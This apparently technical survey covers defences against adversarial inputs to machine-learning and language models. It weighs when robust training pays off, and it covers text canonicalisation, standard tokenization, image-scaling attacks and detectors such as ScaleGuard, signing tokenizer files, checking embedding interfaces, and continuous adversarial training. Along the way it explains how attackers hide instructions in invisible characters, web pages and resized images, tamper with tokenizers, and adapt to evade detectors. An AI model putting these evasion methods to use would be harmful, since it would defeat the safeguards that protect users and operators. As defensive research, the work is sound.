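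An attacker may not need gradients to automate a search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best one and repeats. This adapts an existing attack that uses gradients to choose promising changes, but the random version needs only a measure of how well each change worked. The claim that "real attackers don't compute gradients" could therefore be true even if attackers used automated searches every day.

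Anyone with suitable hardware can compute gradients for an open-weight model. Someone who only wants harmful answers from a private copy doesn't need them, since versions retrained to give such answers are already available. Gradients are more useful to an attacker preparing a text or image to use against another company's product built on the same model. This attacker can search for a working input in private, without triggering query limits, and submit only the final result.

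Some systems remain difficult to attack in this way. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) points out that outsiders can't see the output of software that monitors a company's network for intruders. An attacker can make random changes without feedback, but the results are inconsistent. The paper's experiments also indicate that regularly retraining the detector can make computed attacks less effective, even if the new training data contains no attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against computed attacks on these detectors take a lot of resources and add little protection. A public chatbot is a much easier target for an automated search, because the attacker sees its answer to every attempt.

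Pasting an invisible character into a document or setting text in white on a white background requires very little skill and no gradient calculations. If attackers choose the easiest method that works, they have good reason to use corrupted text wherever it gets past a filter or a human reviewer. An image-scaling attack is harder than corrupting text but easier than a gradient-based attack, since the attacker has to work out how a product resizes pictures but needs no access to the model.

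### When a more robust model is worth its cost

A company can respond by training a robust model, which makes fewer mistakes on altered inputs. Such models are expensive to train and usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare this loss of accuracy with the damage that attacks would otherwise do.

Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of all inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Let r be the cost of an error caused by an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If an ordinary error costs 1, the average cost per input is

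(1 − p)(1 − A) + r·p.

The robust model is wrong with probability 1 − A + z. The calculation assumes that attacks fool it no more often than ordinary inputs do, so its average cost is

(1 − A + z)(1 − p + r·p).

The two costs are equal when

z = r·p·A / (1 − p + r·p).

The robust model is cheaper only if it loses less accuracy than this. (The paper's own simplification for unequal costs omits a factor of z, but its starting equation leads to this formula.)

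If both kinds of error cost the same, r is 1 and the formula reduces to z = A·p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks. The ordinary model makes 495 errors on the other 9,900 inputs and fails on all 100 attacks, which adds up to 595 errors. A model that is 94.05% accurate on all inputs, including attacks, also makes 595 errors.

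The result is very different if attacks are much more costly. At r = 100, the limit is 0.95 / 1.99, or about 48 points. By this calculation, a company would be better off with a model that was wrong more than half the time, although nobody would want to use one. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a lender may recover money it lent to an honest customer by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

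The table gives the largest worthwhile loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for an ordinary model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 47.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 | 86.4 |

When attacks are rare, the limit depends almost entirely on r multiplied by p, so making attacks ten times as costly has nearly the same effect as making them ten times as common. Companies rarely know either number. Raff and colleagues rate both for several types of attack, using labels such as "low" and "high", and say the ratings rest partly on their own judgement.

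The count of planted instructions on web pages allows a rough estimate of when a defence is worthwhile for an agent that reads pages at random. If 8 pages in a million contain an attack, a defence that lowers accuracy by one percentage point is worthwhile only when a successful attack does about 1,330 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake. Models obey few of these instructions, so the ratio would have to be much higher. But an attack on an agent with access to a bank account could plausibly do that much damage, and an attacker who targets that agent won't rely on it finding the page by chance.

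### What the calculation leaves out

The assumption that attacks fool the robust model no more often than ordinary inputs do is very generous, since attackers adapt to defences. If a share t of attacks still succeeds, the limit becomes

z = r·p·(1 − t) / (1 − p).

When attacks make up 1% of inputs and r = 10, the original formula allows a loss of 8.7 points. The limit falls to 5.1 points if half the attacks still succeed, and to 1.0 if 90% do.

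The formula also leaves out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues cite a range of $40 to $100,000 for training an ordinary model, and say that a robust one can need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. At the bottom of both ranges, the robust model would cost $4,000, which is $3,960 more than the ordinary one. If 1% of inputs are attacks, every error costs $1 and the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, it saves $0.0095 − $0.005 = $0.0045 per input. It would have to process 880,000 inputs to recover the extra training cost. If the ordinary model cost $100,000 and the robust one 1,000 times as much, it would have to process about 22 billion. These prices are for older, smaller models, so the example only illustrates the calculation.

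The model also fits assistants poorly. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but an assistant may write a slightly worse summary, reveal private data or delete a file, and a single value of r can't describe all of these. The share of attacks isn't fixed either, because attackers will send more if they work and are profitable.

### Cheaper protections

Raff and colleagues mainly recommend looking first for protections outside the model. A company can require a credit card or security key before anyone uses a service, add handwritten rules, or retrain the model often enough that old attacks stop working. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew a system thoroughly seldom succeeded on the first attempt, and therefore suggest cutting off users after several suspicious inputs. This would do little to stop someone who had already perfected the attack on a private copy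 of the system.

A hypothetical example shows how a cheap protection can beat both models. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and each successful attack costs 10 times as much as an ordinary error. The robust model is 90% accurate. The protection costs as much as 50 ordinary errors and stops 80% of attacks.

| Choice | Cost of ordinary errors | Cost of successful attacks | Cost of protection | Total |
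|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 495 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,495 |
| Robust model, without training cost | 990 | 100 | 0 | 1,090 |
| Ordinary model with cheap protection | 495 | 200 | 50 | 745 |

The robust model would be the better choice if the protection stopped fewer than 45.5% of attacks, provided the model's extra training cost was small enough. A protection that blocks legitimate users would also cost more than the table shows.

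Many companies may be unable to defend their models. Raff and colleagues cite a study of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models.

Random audits would help a company estimate its own risk. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, the true share is probably below 1 in 1,000. At r = 100, the limit on lost accuracy could still be as high as 8.6 points, so a company may need a robust model even after a clean audit if attacks are very costly. Reviewers need to see each input as the model received it, or they may mistake an image-scaling attack for an ordinary picture.

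Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for governments, banks and successful suppliers of models to other companies, because attackers have more to gain from these targets. They also find robust methods most useful when an earlier break-in has exposed the model, or when customers receive a copy that attackers can study. In one of their cases, researchers examined an antivirus product sold to the public and found text that, when added to malicious files, made its model treat them as safe. Attackers can study any open-weight model in the same way, so a company that builds a product on one has more reason to consider a robust model than the average company in Raff and colleagues' calculation.

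## Defences applied before the model

Software can remove or block many corrupted inputs before a model processes them, and this usually costs far less than training a more robust model. The evidence is strongest for image resizing. In one trial, a resizing method that draws on more of the original pixels stopped almost every conventional image-scaling attack and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. The usual advice for text, model files and interfaces is mostly sound, but there is little evidence on how many attacks it stops. A malicious instruction in ordinary, visible English will get past nearly all of these defences.

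### Cleaning text before checking it

Canonicalisation of text usually starts with Unicode normalisation, which has four standard forms. NFC merges a letter and a separate accent into one character, so é becomes the same code point whether it was encoded as one character or two. NFD does the reverse, splitting an accented letter into a letter and an accent. NFKC and NFKD also replace characters that Unicode defines as variants of others. Under NFKC, the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting become ordinary ones, so a filter that looks for "deny" also finds the wide version. But NFKC turns 10² into 102, which could be a serious error in a question about a medicine. Developers of a service that handles mathematics may therefore choose NFC and make the filter search for the wide letters as well.

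None of the four Unicode normalisation forms replaces look-alikes from another alphabet. If someone puts a Cyrillic е into "deny", it stays there because it is a legitimate letter. Replacing such letters everywhere would damage Russian text, where "сор" (litter) would become the English word "cop". Flagging words that mix alphabets is safer, but it produces false alarms for terms such as "μm" (micrometre), which combines a Greek letter with a Latin one.

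Normalisation doesn't remove invisible characters either, so that takes a separate cleaning step, which should run before the filter. In the administrator example, an invisible character inside "deny" got the request past the filter. If the cleaning step removes that character only after the filter's check, the model receives "deny all users" intact. This helps the attacker, because the model no longer has to recover the word from two pieces.

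The service should clean the text once and give the same result to the filter and the model. Removing a character can bring a letter and a separate accent together, so the software should normalise the text again afterwards. If it shortens long inputs, it should do so before the filter runs. Otherwise the filter may approve a request because of a condition that is cut off before the text reaches the model.

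A user can type the characters that spell a control token, such as the marker for a new speaker, and a tokenizer without safeguards will convert them into the real token. Some tokenizers have a setting that encodes these characters as ordinary text, so that only the chat template can produce the control token. A filter has to check token IDs to distinguish the typed characters from the real token, because both look the same as text.

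Converting a web page to plain text removes the styling that marks text as hidden. A converter could remove the hidden text first, but this could also remove useful text, such as menus that open on a click and descriptions for blind readers. Khodayari and colleagues compared page formats but didn't test this defence.

### What blanket removal breaks

The simplest cleaning program deletes every character that doesn't appear on screen. Some of those characters have legitimate uses, such as controlling whether the display software joins the symbols on either side.

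| Text | Invisible characters in it | Result of deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| Family emoji | Joiners between the people | Several separate people |
| Flag of Scotland emoji | Tag characters after a black flag | A plain black flag |
| A Persian word meaning "a letter" (one that people post) | A non-joiner between two parts of the word | A Persian word meaning "names of" |
| The name of Sri Lanka in Sinhala | A joiner within a cluster of consonants | The wrong letter shapes |

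A broken emoji is usually harmless, but in the Persian example the cleaning program changes the meaning of a sentence. Here the defence itself corrupts the input, and only for people who write in certain languages, so an operator who tests the program in English won't notice.

A better program keeps joiners only where the script needs them or where they belong to a recognised emoji. It would delete the invisible character between "de" and "ny", which has no function in English. It can keep the few tag characters used in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, but would still remove the long runs that can spell out a hidden sentence.

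This takes more work than blanket removal, because the rules have to keep up with new emoji and cover many scripts. An attacker may also still be able to hide some information in the joiners that the program allows. For files that people install deliberately, such as agent skills, a warning is probably better than silent deletion, because invisible characters are unusual in an English instruction file and the user can ask the publisher why they are there.

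### One standard tokenization

A service that accepts token numbers can convert them to text and tokenize that text again, so that the model receives the standard tokens. In the toy vocabulary, a customer can spell "deny" from two pieces by sending 8 and 9. The service converts these to "deny", which the tokenizer encodes as 4. Tokens that stand for fragments of a character may not convert cleanly, so the service should reject sequences that don't form valid text.

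This removes the attacker's choice of split. It should lower the average harmfulness score in *Adversarial Tokenization* from 0.29 to 0.11, the score for normal splits, but no further, because the model still receives the same request. It does not remove invisible characters, so cleaning has to come first.

Rejecting every input with an unusual token split would be simpler than converting it to the standard split, but it would also block legitimate users. For example, a program that tokenizes two parts of a document separately and joins the results will split "deny" unusually if the boundary falls inside the word. Conversion avoids this problem but can remove useful splits. Llama 3.1 was nearly twice as accurate at ten-digit arithmetic when Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, and strict conversion would undo that grouping.

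### Resizing that uses more pixels

Image-scaling attacks exploit resizing software that ignores most of a picture's pixels. Anti-aliased resizing defends against them by using many more of those pixels. When a picture shrinks to a twentieth of its width and height, each new pixel corresponds to 400 original ones, but ordinary bilinear resizing uses only four of them. If the area is light grey, with a value of 200, an attacker can make the new pixel nearly black by changing those four to 20. If the software averages all 400, the attacker has to turn 360 of them completely black to get the same result, which anyone would notice. Most anti-aliased methods give some pixels more weight than others, but the attacker faces the same difficulty.

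Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, hid a small picture in each of 1,000 large photographs and gave the altered photographs to Inception V3, an image classifier that needs pictures of 299 by 299 pixels.

| Pictures | Resizing | Classifier names the large picture correctly | Classifier names the hidden picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Default | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Attacked | Default | 0.2% | 86.6% |
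| Clean | Anti-aliased | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| Attacked | Anti-aliased | 82.1% | 0.3% |

The attack gave Lohn complete control of the classifier with default resizing and almost none with anti-aliasing. It also reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a classifier it wasn't built for, from 71.3% to 34.3% on the large pictures, although VGG16 uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and never recognised the hidden ones. Anti-aliasing brought VGG16's accuracy back to 67.7%.

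Anti-aliasing lowered Inception's accuracy on clean pictures by 1.9 percentage points, probably because it blurs them slightly. Under the break-even formula from Raff and colleagues, that loss is worthwhile if attacks make up more than about 2.2% of inputs, assuming a successful attack does no more damage than an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much damage, the threshold falls to about 1 in 4,500 inputs. Lohn also warns that anti-aliased resizing can be orders of magnitude slower for large pictures, which matters for a system that has to respond immediately.

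Another method repairs the picture before resizing it. The software finds the pixels that the resizer will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours. In the earlier toy row, the resizer uses a pixel with a value of 20 surrounded by pixels of 200, so the filter changes it to 200 and the hidden content disappears. To beat the filter, an attacker must also alter about half the neighbours. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that in earlier tests such filters withstood attackers who knew about them, because the changes needed to beat the filters became visible.

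### Why the choice of method isn't enough

Trail of Bits nevertheless advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method. Attacks aren't limited to the three common methods, and the choice of software library matters too. In 2020, Lohn found that TensorFlow and OpenCV, two widely used libraries, were vulnerable by default, while Pillow was harder to attack. PyTorch's image tools used Pillow, but developers could replace them with a faster version built on OpenCV, which could have made their systems easier to attack.

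Later attacks support the advice. Zhao and colleagues hid text in the broad pattern of light and dark in their pictures, and averaging hardly affected them. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without any defence, 67% after either median filtering or blurring, 69% after JPEG compression, and 68% after random parts of the picture were covered. These differences are small enough to be chance.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a combined attack on the resizer and the model that can get past a median filter. Such a filter normally hinders an attacker who searches by trial and error, because changing a pixel value may not change the filter's output. For example, the median of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. Raising the 2 to 3 raises the median to 3, but raising that value further has no effect, so the attacker can't tell which way to search. The attack avoids this problem by using a weighted average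 in place of the median when estimating the search direction.

The researchers tested five defences. Against four of them, the combined attack still did better than an attack on the model alone, although those four can block a conventional image-scaling attack. The fifth, which replaced pixels with randomly chosen neighbours, withstood the combined attack. However, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues concluded from experiments and theory in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that randomly transforming the input is not a dependable defence in general.

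An attacker may also be able to tamper with a picture before it reaches the usual defences. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) alters the raw data from a camera's sensor, and the changes survive the camera's processing and produce a different picture when the image is resized. This requires much more access than uploading a picture.

### Size limits and previews

The most direct defence is not to shrink pictures. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead, so that the model receives each picture at its uploaded size. This should also work against Zhao and colleagues' pictures, whose text becomes readable mainly after drastic shrinking.

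The drawback is that many ordinary pictures are too large. A phone photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels needs about 15,400 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, roughly ten times the limit on Anthropic's standard tier. If the service rejects it, the user has to shrink it before trying again. That moves the risk to the user's own software, but the user can look at the smaller picture before sending it. The service's limit must also match the model's. If a website allows 2,000 pixels and the model accepts 1,000, software between them will still resize the picture.

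Where a service must resize images, Trail of Bits recommends always showing users the picture that the model will receive, including in text terminals and programming interfaces. The preview must be the actual processed file, because a thumbnail that a website makes separately may use a different size or resizing method and show something else. Lohn built a picture that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 by 299 pixels and a boat at 224 by 224. With such a picture, a preview at the wrong size would reassure a user even though the model received a different image.

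Trail of Bits didn't measure how often people notice a hidden instruction in a preview. Users who upload one picture and look at the preview would probably notice it, but they may not check any previews when they upload fifty. A preview doesn't help when an agent collects pictures by itself.

### Detecting suspicious pictures

Detection lets the operator know that somebody attempted an attack, which repairing the picture alone does not. A company can also use detection to check a collection of training pictures or to protect a product whose resizing code it can't change.

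*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combines three detection methods. It shrinks a picture and enlarges it again to check whether it still resembles the original, applies a filter that brings out hidden pixels, and looks for unusual peaks in the picture's frequencies. The paper reports 99.9% accuracy when the defender knew the attack method and 99.8% when they didn't, taking under 174 milliseconds on average on an ordinary computer.

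Quiring and colleagues retested these methods separately across three software libraries, and the results varied widely. Shrinking and enlarging reached 98.54% with one measure of similarity, while the best version of the filter reached 85.15% and the frequency test 50%, no better than guessing. Ordinary photographs can also have frequency peaks, for instance from the regular pattern of a car's radiator grille.

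Quiring and colleagues improved the frequency test by calculating where an attack's peaks should be. A conventional attack alters pixels at regular intervals, such as every fourth one, and the sizes of the original and resized pictures determine the interval. The team's "peak distance" method measures how far the strongest peaks are from the predicted positions, and "peak spectrum" measures the strength of the frequencies at those positions. They also tested filters that repair suspicious pixels and compare the result with the original, either across the whole picture or patch by patch.

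| Method | Accuracy, whole picture changed | Accuracy, small area changed | Attacks caught, small area changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 80.98% | about 63% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.90% | 89.81% | about 81% |
| Repair and compare, whole picture | 99.80% | 50.15% | about 1% |
| Repair and compare, by patches | 96.54% | 76.38% | about 54% |

The last column can be calculated from the accuracy and the rate of false alarms. Half the test pictures were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would still be 50% accurate. Patch-based repair caught only slightly more than half of the attacks on a small area. Quiring and colleagues say it detects at least three out of four, but that figure is its accuracy on clean and attacked pictures together.

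The researchers then adapted the attack to the frequency detectors. Adding faint extra peaks reduced the accuracy of the peak-distance method from 100% to 61.88%, and the attack still worked on 99.32% of pictures. If two thirds of the pictures in this test were attacks, as the reported figures suggest, the detector caught about 43% of them. Weakening the expected peaks also worked against the peak-spectrum method, but it made attacks that change the whole picture less reliable. Their success rate had fallen to 83.71% by the time the detector's accuracy was down to 63.10%. Both adaptations reduced the pictures' brightness and contrast somewhat.

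Methods that compare pixels should be harder to evade, since an attacker can't easily change what a picture becomes after resizing and also keep it the same. Quiring and colleagues support this mainly with reasoning and earlier tests of the repair filters. They concede that an attacker might get past the patch-based versions by spreading a small change over several patches, so they recommend using both kinds of detector, together with safe resizing.

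A comparison also has to use the right measure. A brightness histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are, so two very different pictures can have the same histogram. Comparing histograms detected ordinary attacks with 98.85% accuracy in the 2023 tests, but in 2020 Quiring and Rieck had already built an attack that changes the content while keeping the histogram similar. A defence that detects ordinary attacks accurately can therefore be almost useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

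When attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 1 in 10,000 uploads is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 1% of clean pictures. Out of a million uploads, it will flag 100 attacks and about 10,000 clean pictures, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. The peak-distance method raised no false alarms on the roughly 290 clean pictures in its test, but a test that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 1%.

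### Comparing the text at several sizes

The frequency detectors detect regularly spaced changes, which the pictures by Zhao and colleagues don't depend on. Detecting such pictures requires comparing what a model can read in them at different sizes. Zeeshan and Satti suggested such checks in 2025 but didn't test them.

Zhao and colleagues built a defence called ScaleGuard, which checks pictures before they reach the model. It reads the text in a picture at 512 pixels, then in nine smaller copies, one for each combination of three sizes and three resizing methods. If words appear consistently in the small copies but not in the large one, it rejects the picture. After choosing ScaleGuard's settings on a separate set of pictures, they tested it on 70 attacks and 70 matching clean pictures. The attack's success rate fell from 61.4% to 24.3%, and ScaleGuard rejected none of the clean pictures.

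In another test, the attacker trained on pictures that had got past ScaleGuard. On 40 new attacks, ScaleGuard still reduced the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, although it rejected 27.5% of the adapted attacks, down from 40.0% before adaptation. The test covered only one round of adaptation, and a determined attacker would continue.

The size of the benefit depends partly on which judge scores the answers. When Zhao and colleagues used a stricter judge, the attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. For the adapted attack, the stricter judge counted seven successes without the defence and three with it, too few to rule out chance. ScaleGuard raised no false alarms on 110 clean pictures, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.7%. It has to read each picture ten times, which could require a lot of computing for a busy service, and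 Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this takes.

A check that compares a picture at different sizes would miss an instruction that appears at every size. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested defences against instructions in images on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 47%, 47% and 85% of the time respectively. The paper tested heavy JPEG compression, halving the resolution and restoring it, and using a separate model to extract the text and supply it alongside the picture. None of these brought the success rate close to zero on all three models.

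### Hashes and signatures for model files

An operator can detect a tampered file by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short number that a program calculates from the file's contents, with the hash of the original. Changing any part of the file, such as the four digits in NVIDIA's edit of "deny", gives a completely different hash. But the comparison won't reveal the tampering if the attacker has also replaced the original hash. An attacker who can edit a tokenizer file in an online repository can probably edit a hash on the same page.

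A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the list came from that publisher, and recalculate the hashes to confirm that the files match the list. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered list.

The list has to cover every file that affects the input or output, not just the weights.

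| File | What an unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Change the model's behaviour directly |
| Tokenizer and list of special tokens | Swap words, or alter tool calls on the way out |
| Chat template | Add instructions, or mark text with the wrong speaker |
| Image settings | Change the picture size, colour adjustment or resizing method |
| Model configuration and added weights from fine-tuning | Load the model incorrectly or change its behaviour |
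| Program code | Run anything on the operator's computer |

The image settings are easy to overlook, but if one of them selects the resizing method, changing it could bring back a weakness the operator had already fixed. The software should also reject files that aren't on the list, since a program may use an extra template instead of the signed one.

A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe. Someone who publishes an altered copy of Phi-4 under another name can sign it with their own key, and the signature will be valid because the file did come from them. The user still has to check that the signer is Microsoft. A genuine publisher can also sign a faulty template by mistake. In the vocabulary transplant that Liu and colleagues studied, the publisher of the donor model put the harmful token there, so the model could have a valid signature.

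Converted and fine-tuned models are harder to verify because their weights legitimately differ from the original. The original signature no longer applies, so users have to trust whoever made the new version. But the tokenizer usually stays the same, so an operator can compare its hash with the original publisher's and ask for an explanation if they differ.

In its article on tokenizer tampering, NVIDIA urges companies to track and audit tokenizers as well as models, and points to a model-signing group at OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source software security. Scanning on public sites offers less protection, because an edited vocabulary contains no code for scanners to detect, and they have missed malicious code too.

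### Checks when the model loads

A check at download can't detect later changes, such as an edit to the stored copy. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could also make the program load files from a different folder, or plant a script that changes the tokenizer when a developer opens a notebook, just before the model loads. NVIDIA therefore recommends checking files at runtime as well as in storage.

Ideally, the program reads a file into memory once, then hashes and loads that copy. If it checks the file on disk and then opens it again, somebody could replace the file in between. Hashing takes little time. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, so a computer that can hash 1 GB a second needs 16 seconds at each start. A tokenizer file of a few megabytes takes a few milliseconds.

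Load-time checks don't help if the attacker controls the whole machine and can alter the checking program too. They also can't detect memory faults that occur after the model has loaded. Error-correcting memory is more useful against these because it repairs most single-bit faults.

As well as checking hashes, the software can run a simple test that every token number belongs to exactly one string. This test catches NVIDIA's edit, which gave "deny" and "allow" the same number. It would miss a swap of the two numbers, because each would still belong to one string.

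The operator can also store a short test conversation with its expected token numbers, and check after every update that the conversation still produces them. This catches a swap if the conversation contains the affected words. The test would probably be more useful against accidents. The extra space that made Vicuna answer harmful requests would appear as an unexpected token at the end, and a template applied twice would produce a second set of markers. The test would miss a template that reacts only to a secret phrase.

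### Interfaces and logs

The safest policy is not to accept embeddings from users, which is now vLLM's default. Few public services need this feature. Operators who do need it should limit it to trusted users and check every embedding they receive.

The program should confirm that the data has the right number of dimensions and that each vector has the length the model expects, such as 4,096 entries for Llama 2 7B. It should also check the number format, reject infinite or undefined values, and limit the total size. For the compact format behind CVE-2025-62164, it must confirm that every position lies inside the grid before expanding the data. This check also has to work when the program handles several requests at once, because in a later vLLM flaw two simultaneous requests could interfere with it.

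These checks don't stop a well-formed embedding that defeats the model's refusals. Requiring every vector to match a row of the model's embedding table would stop it, but would also break legitimate uses such as specially tuned prompts, and customers could just send token numbers instead. Yuan and colleagues suggest replacing each vector with the nearest real token, which has a similar drawback. This replacement should undo small changes, but a large change may leave the vector closer to a different token than to the original.

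Good logs let an investigator find out what happened in an attack, though they won't stop it. NVIDIA recommends logging tokens as well as text. The most useful record is the model's final input, meaning the token IDs after templating and the image after resizing, along with hashes of the tokenizer, template and image settings in use.

Logging the inputs a model receives takes little storage for text. Embeddings take up far more space, so an operator could store a 32-byte hash of each one instead. An investigator couldn't reconstruct the input from the hash, but could check whether a suspected copy matches. Logs contain any private information users have entered, so operators need to restrict access to them and delete them after a reasonable time.

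### Defences by point of corruption

"Measured" in the table means that researchers tested the defence against attacks. "Recommended" means that the case for it rests on advice or reasoning.

| Point of corruption | Defence | Evidence | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Unicode normalisation | Recommended | Misses look-alikes; NFKC can change meaning |
| Typed text | Removing invisible characters by context | Recommended | Needs rules for many scripts and emoji |
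| Typed text | Same cleaned text for filter and model | Recommended | Doesn't stop plain malicious instructions |
| Token numbers | Standard tokenization | Measured indirectly: harmfulness score of 0.11 with normal splits, 0.29 with chosen ones | Removes some useful splits |
| Web page | Discarding text that the page hides | Recommended | Can remove useful text |
| Uploaded image | Size limit instead of resizing | Recommended | Rejects many ordinary photographs |
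| Uploaded image | Anti-aliased resizing | Measured: recognition of hidden pictures fell from 86.6% to 0.3% | About 2 points of accuracy; averaging failed against text in broad patterns |
| Uploaded image | Frequency detection | Measured: at least 99.9% accurate for whole-picture changes | Adapted attacks evade it |
| Uploaded image | Comparing text at several sizes | Measured: attack success fell from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after adaptation | Ten readings per picture; small test |
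| Uploaded image | Preview of the processed picture | Recommended | Somebody has to look at it |
| Tokenizer and other model files | Hashes and signatures, checked at download and loading | Recommended | A signed file can still be harmful |
| Embedding interface | Disabling it | Recommended; vLLM's default | Blocks legitimate uses |
| Embedding interface | Checking shape, type and positions | Recommended | Accepts well-formed harmful embeddings |
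| Server memory | Error-correcting memory | Recommended | Doesn't stop an intruder |
| All points | Logging the final input | Recommended | Storage and privacy; works only after the event |

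## Defences inside the model and limits on what it can do

Cleaning an input doesn't help if the corruption happens afterwards, or if the clean text is itself a malicious request. Developers can also train a model to behave well when its embeddings change. On some open-weight models, this has cut the average success rate of standard attacks from about 85% to 10% or less. But in a broader test in 2026, at least one attack still worked on about nine requests in ten, and the trained models refused more harmless requests. Mathematical guarantees exist for classifiers but are hard to extend to free text. It is therefore safer to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to restrict what the model can do without approval.

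### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training on embeddings is a two-level problem. The inner level searches for the most damaging change to a request's embeddings within a size limit. The outer level adjusts the model's weights so that it behaves well even under that change. In symbols, the training looks for

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of L(θ, E(x) + δ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i.

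Here θ stands for the weights, x for a request in the training data, E(x) for its embeddings and δ for the change. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's behaviour gets worse. ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the change to token i (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is the maximum length allowed.

For example, suppose a model refuses a request when 2a + b is greater than 1, where (a, b) is the embedding of the key word. A harmful word at (0.9, 0.2) scores 2.0, so the model refuses. If ε is 0.5, the worst change is about (−0.45, −0.22), which lowers the score by 1.12 to 0.88, and the model answers. Training could correct this by adding 0.2 to every score, which raises the altered word's score to 1.08. But a harmless word's score would then rise from 0.9 to 1.1, and the model would refuse that too. Real training adjusts many weights and can be more selective, but the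 same trade-off appears in nearly all the results.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) made adversarial training practical for chat models. An earlier method, R2D2, searched for harmful text during training and needed about 2,570 passes through the model for each example. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) needs 20, because it follows the gradient of the embeddings for ten steps. One weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAT, compared with 26 minutes with R2D2.

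In CAT, the inner search makes a particular harmful answer as likely as possible. The outer step then makes that answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Training at the same time on ordinary conversations discourages the model from refusing everything. The limit ε was between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding.

This training largely protected models against attacks written as text, which wasn't obvious in advance because altered embeddings usually match no text. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. With a variant called CAPO, which penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour instead of using ordinary conversations, no attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini in the main comparison. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on another model without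 altering the embeddings, it gave no protection, so the alterations were evidently necessary. But the researchers tested only 40 requests, and a model that withstands all 40 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

They also found that the models had learned from the training data to react to the style of a request. The harmful examples were mostly commands, so the trained models tended to refuse commands and accept the same requests when phrased more politely, whether or not they were harmful. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the request began with "Could you please". Standard knowledge tests missed this because they usually leave out the chat template.

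### Later versions and their cost

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tested CAT and a modified version on six open-weight models. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a tuned string of tokens to a request. It also gives each model's win rate, which is how often a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length.

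| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | Modified CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | Modified CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
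| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT made every model harder to attack but also less useful. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, a drop few operators would accept.

The modification comes from a theoretical result about a simplified model that learns from N examples in its prompt, M of which an attacker can alter by up to ρ. Its error is at most proportional to

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴ + … ) / (s_min⁴ + ε⁴),

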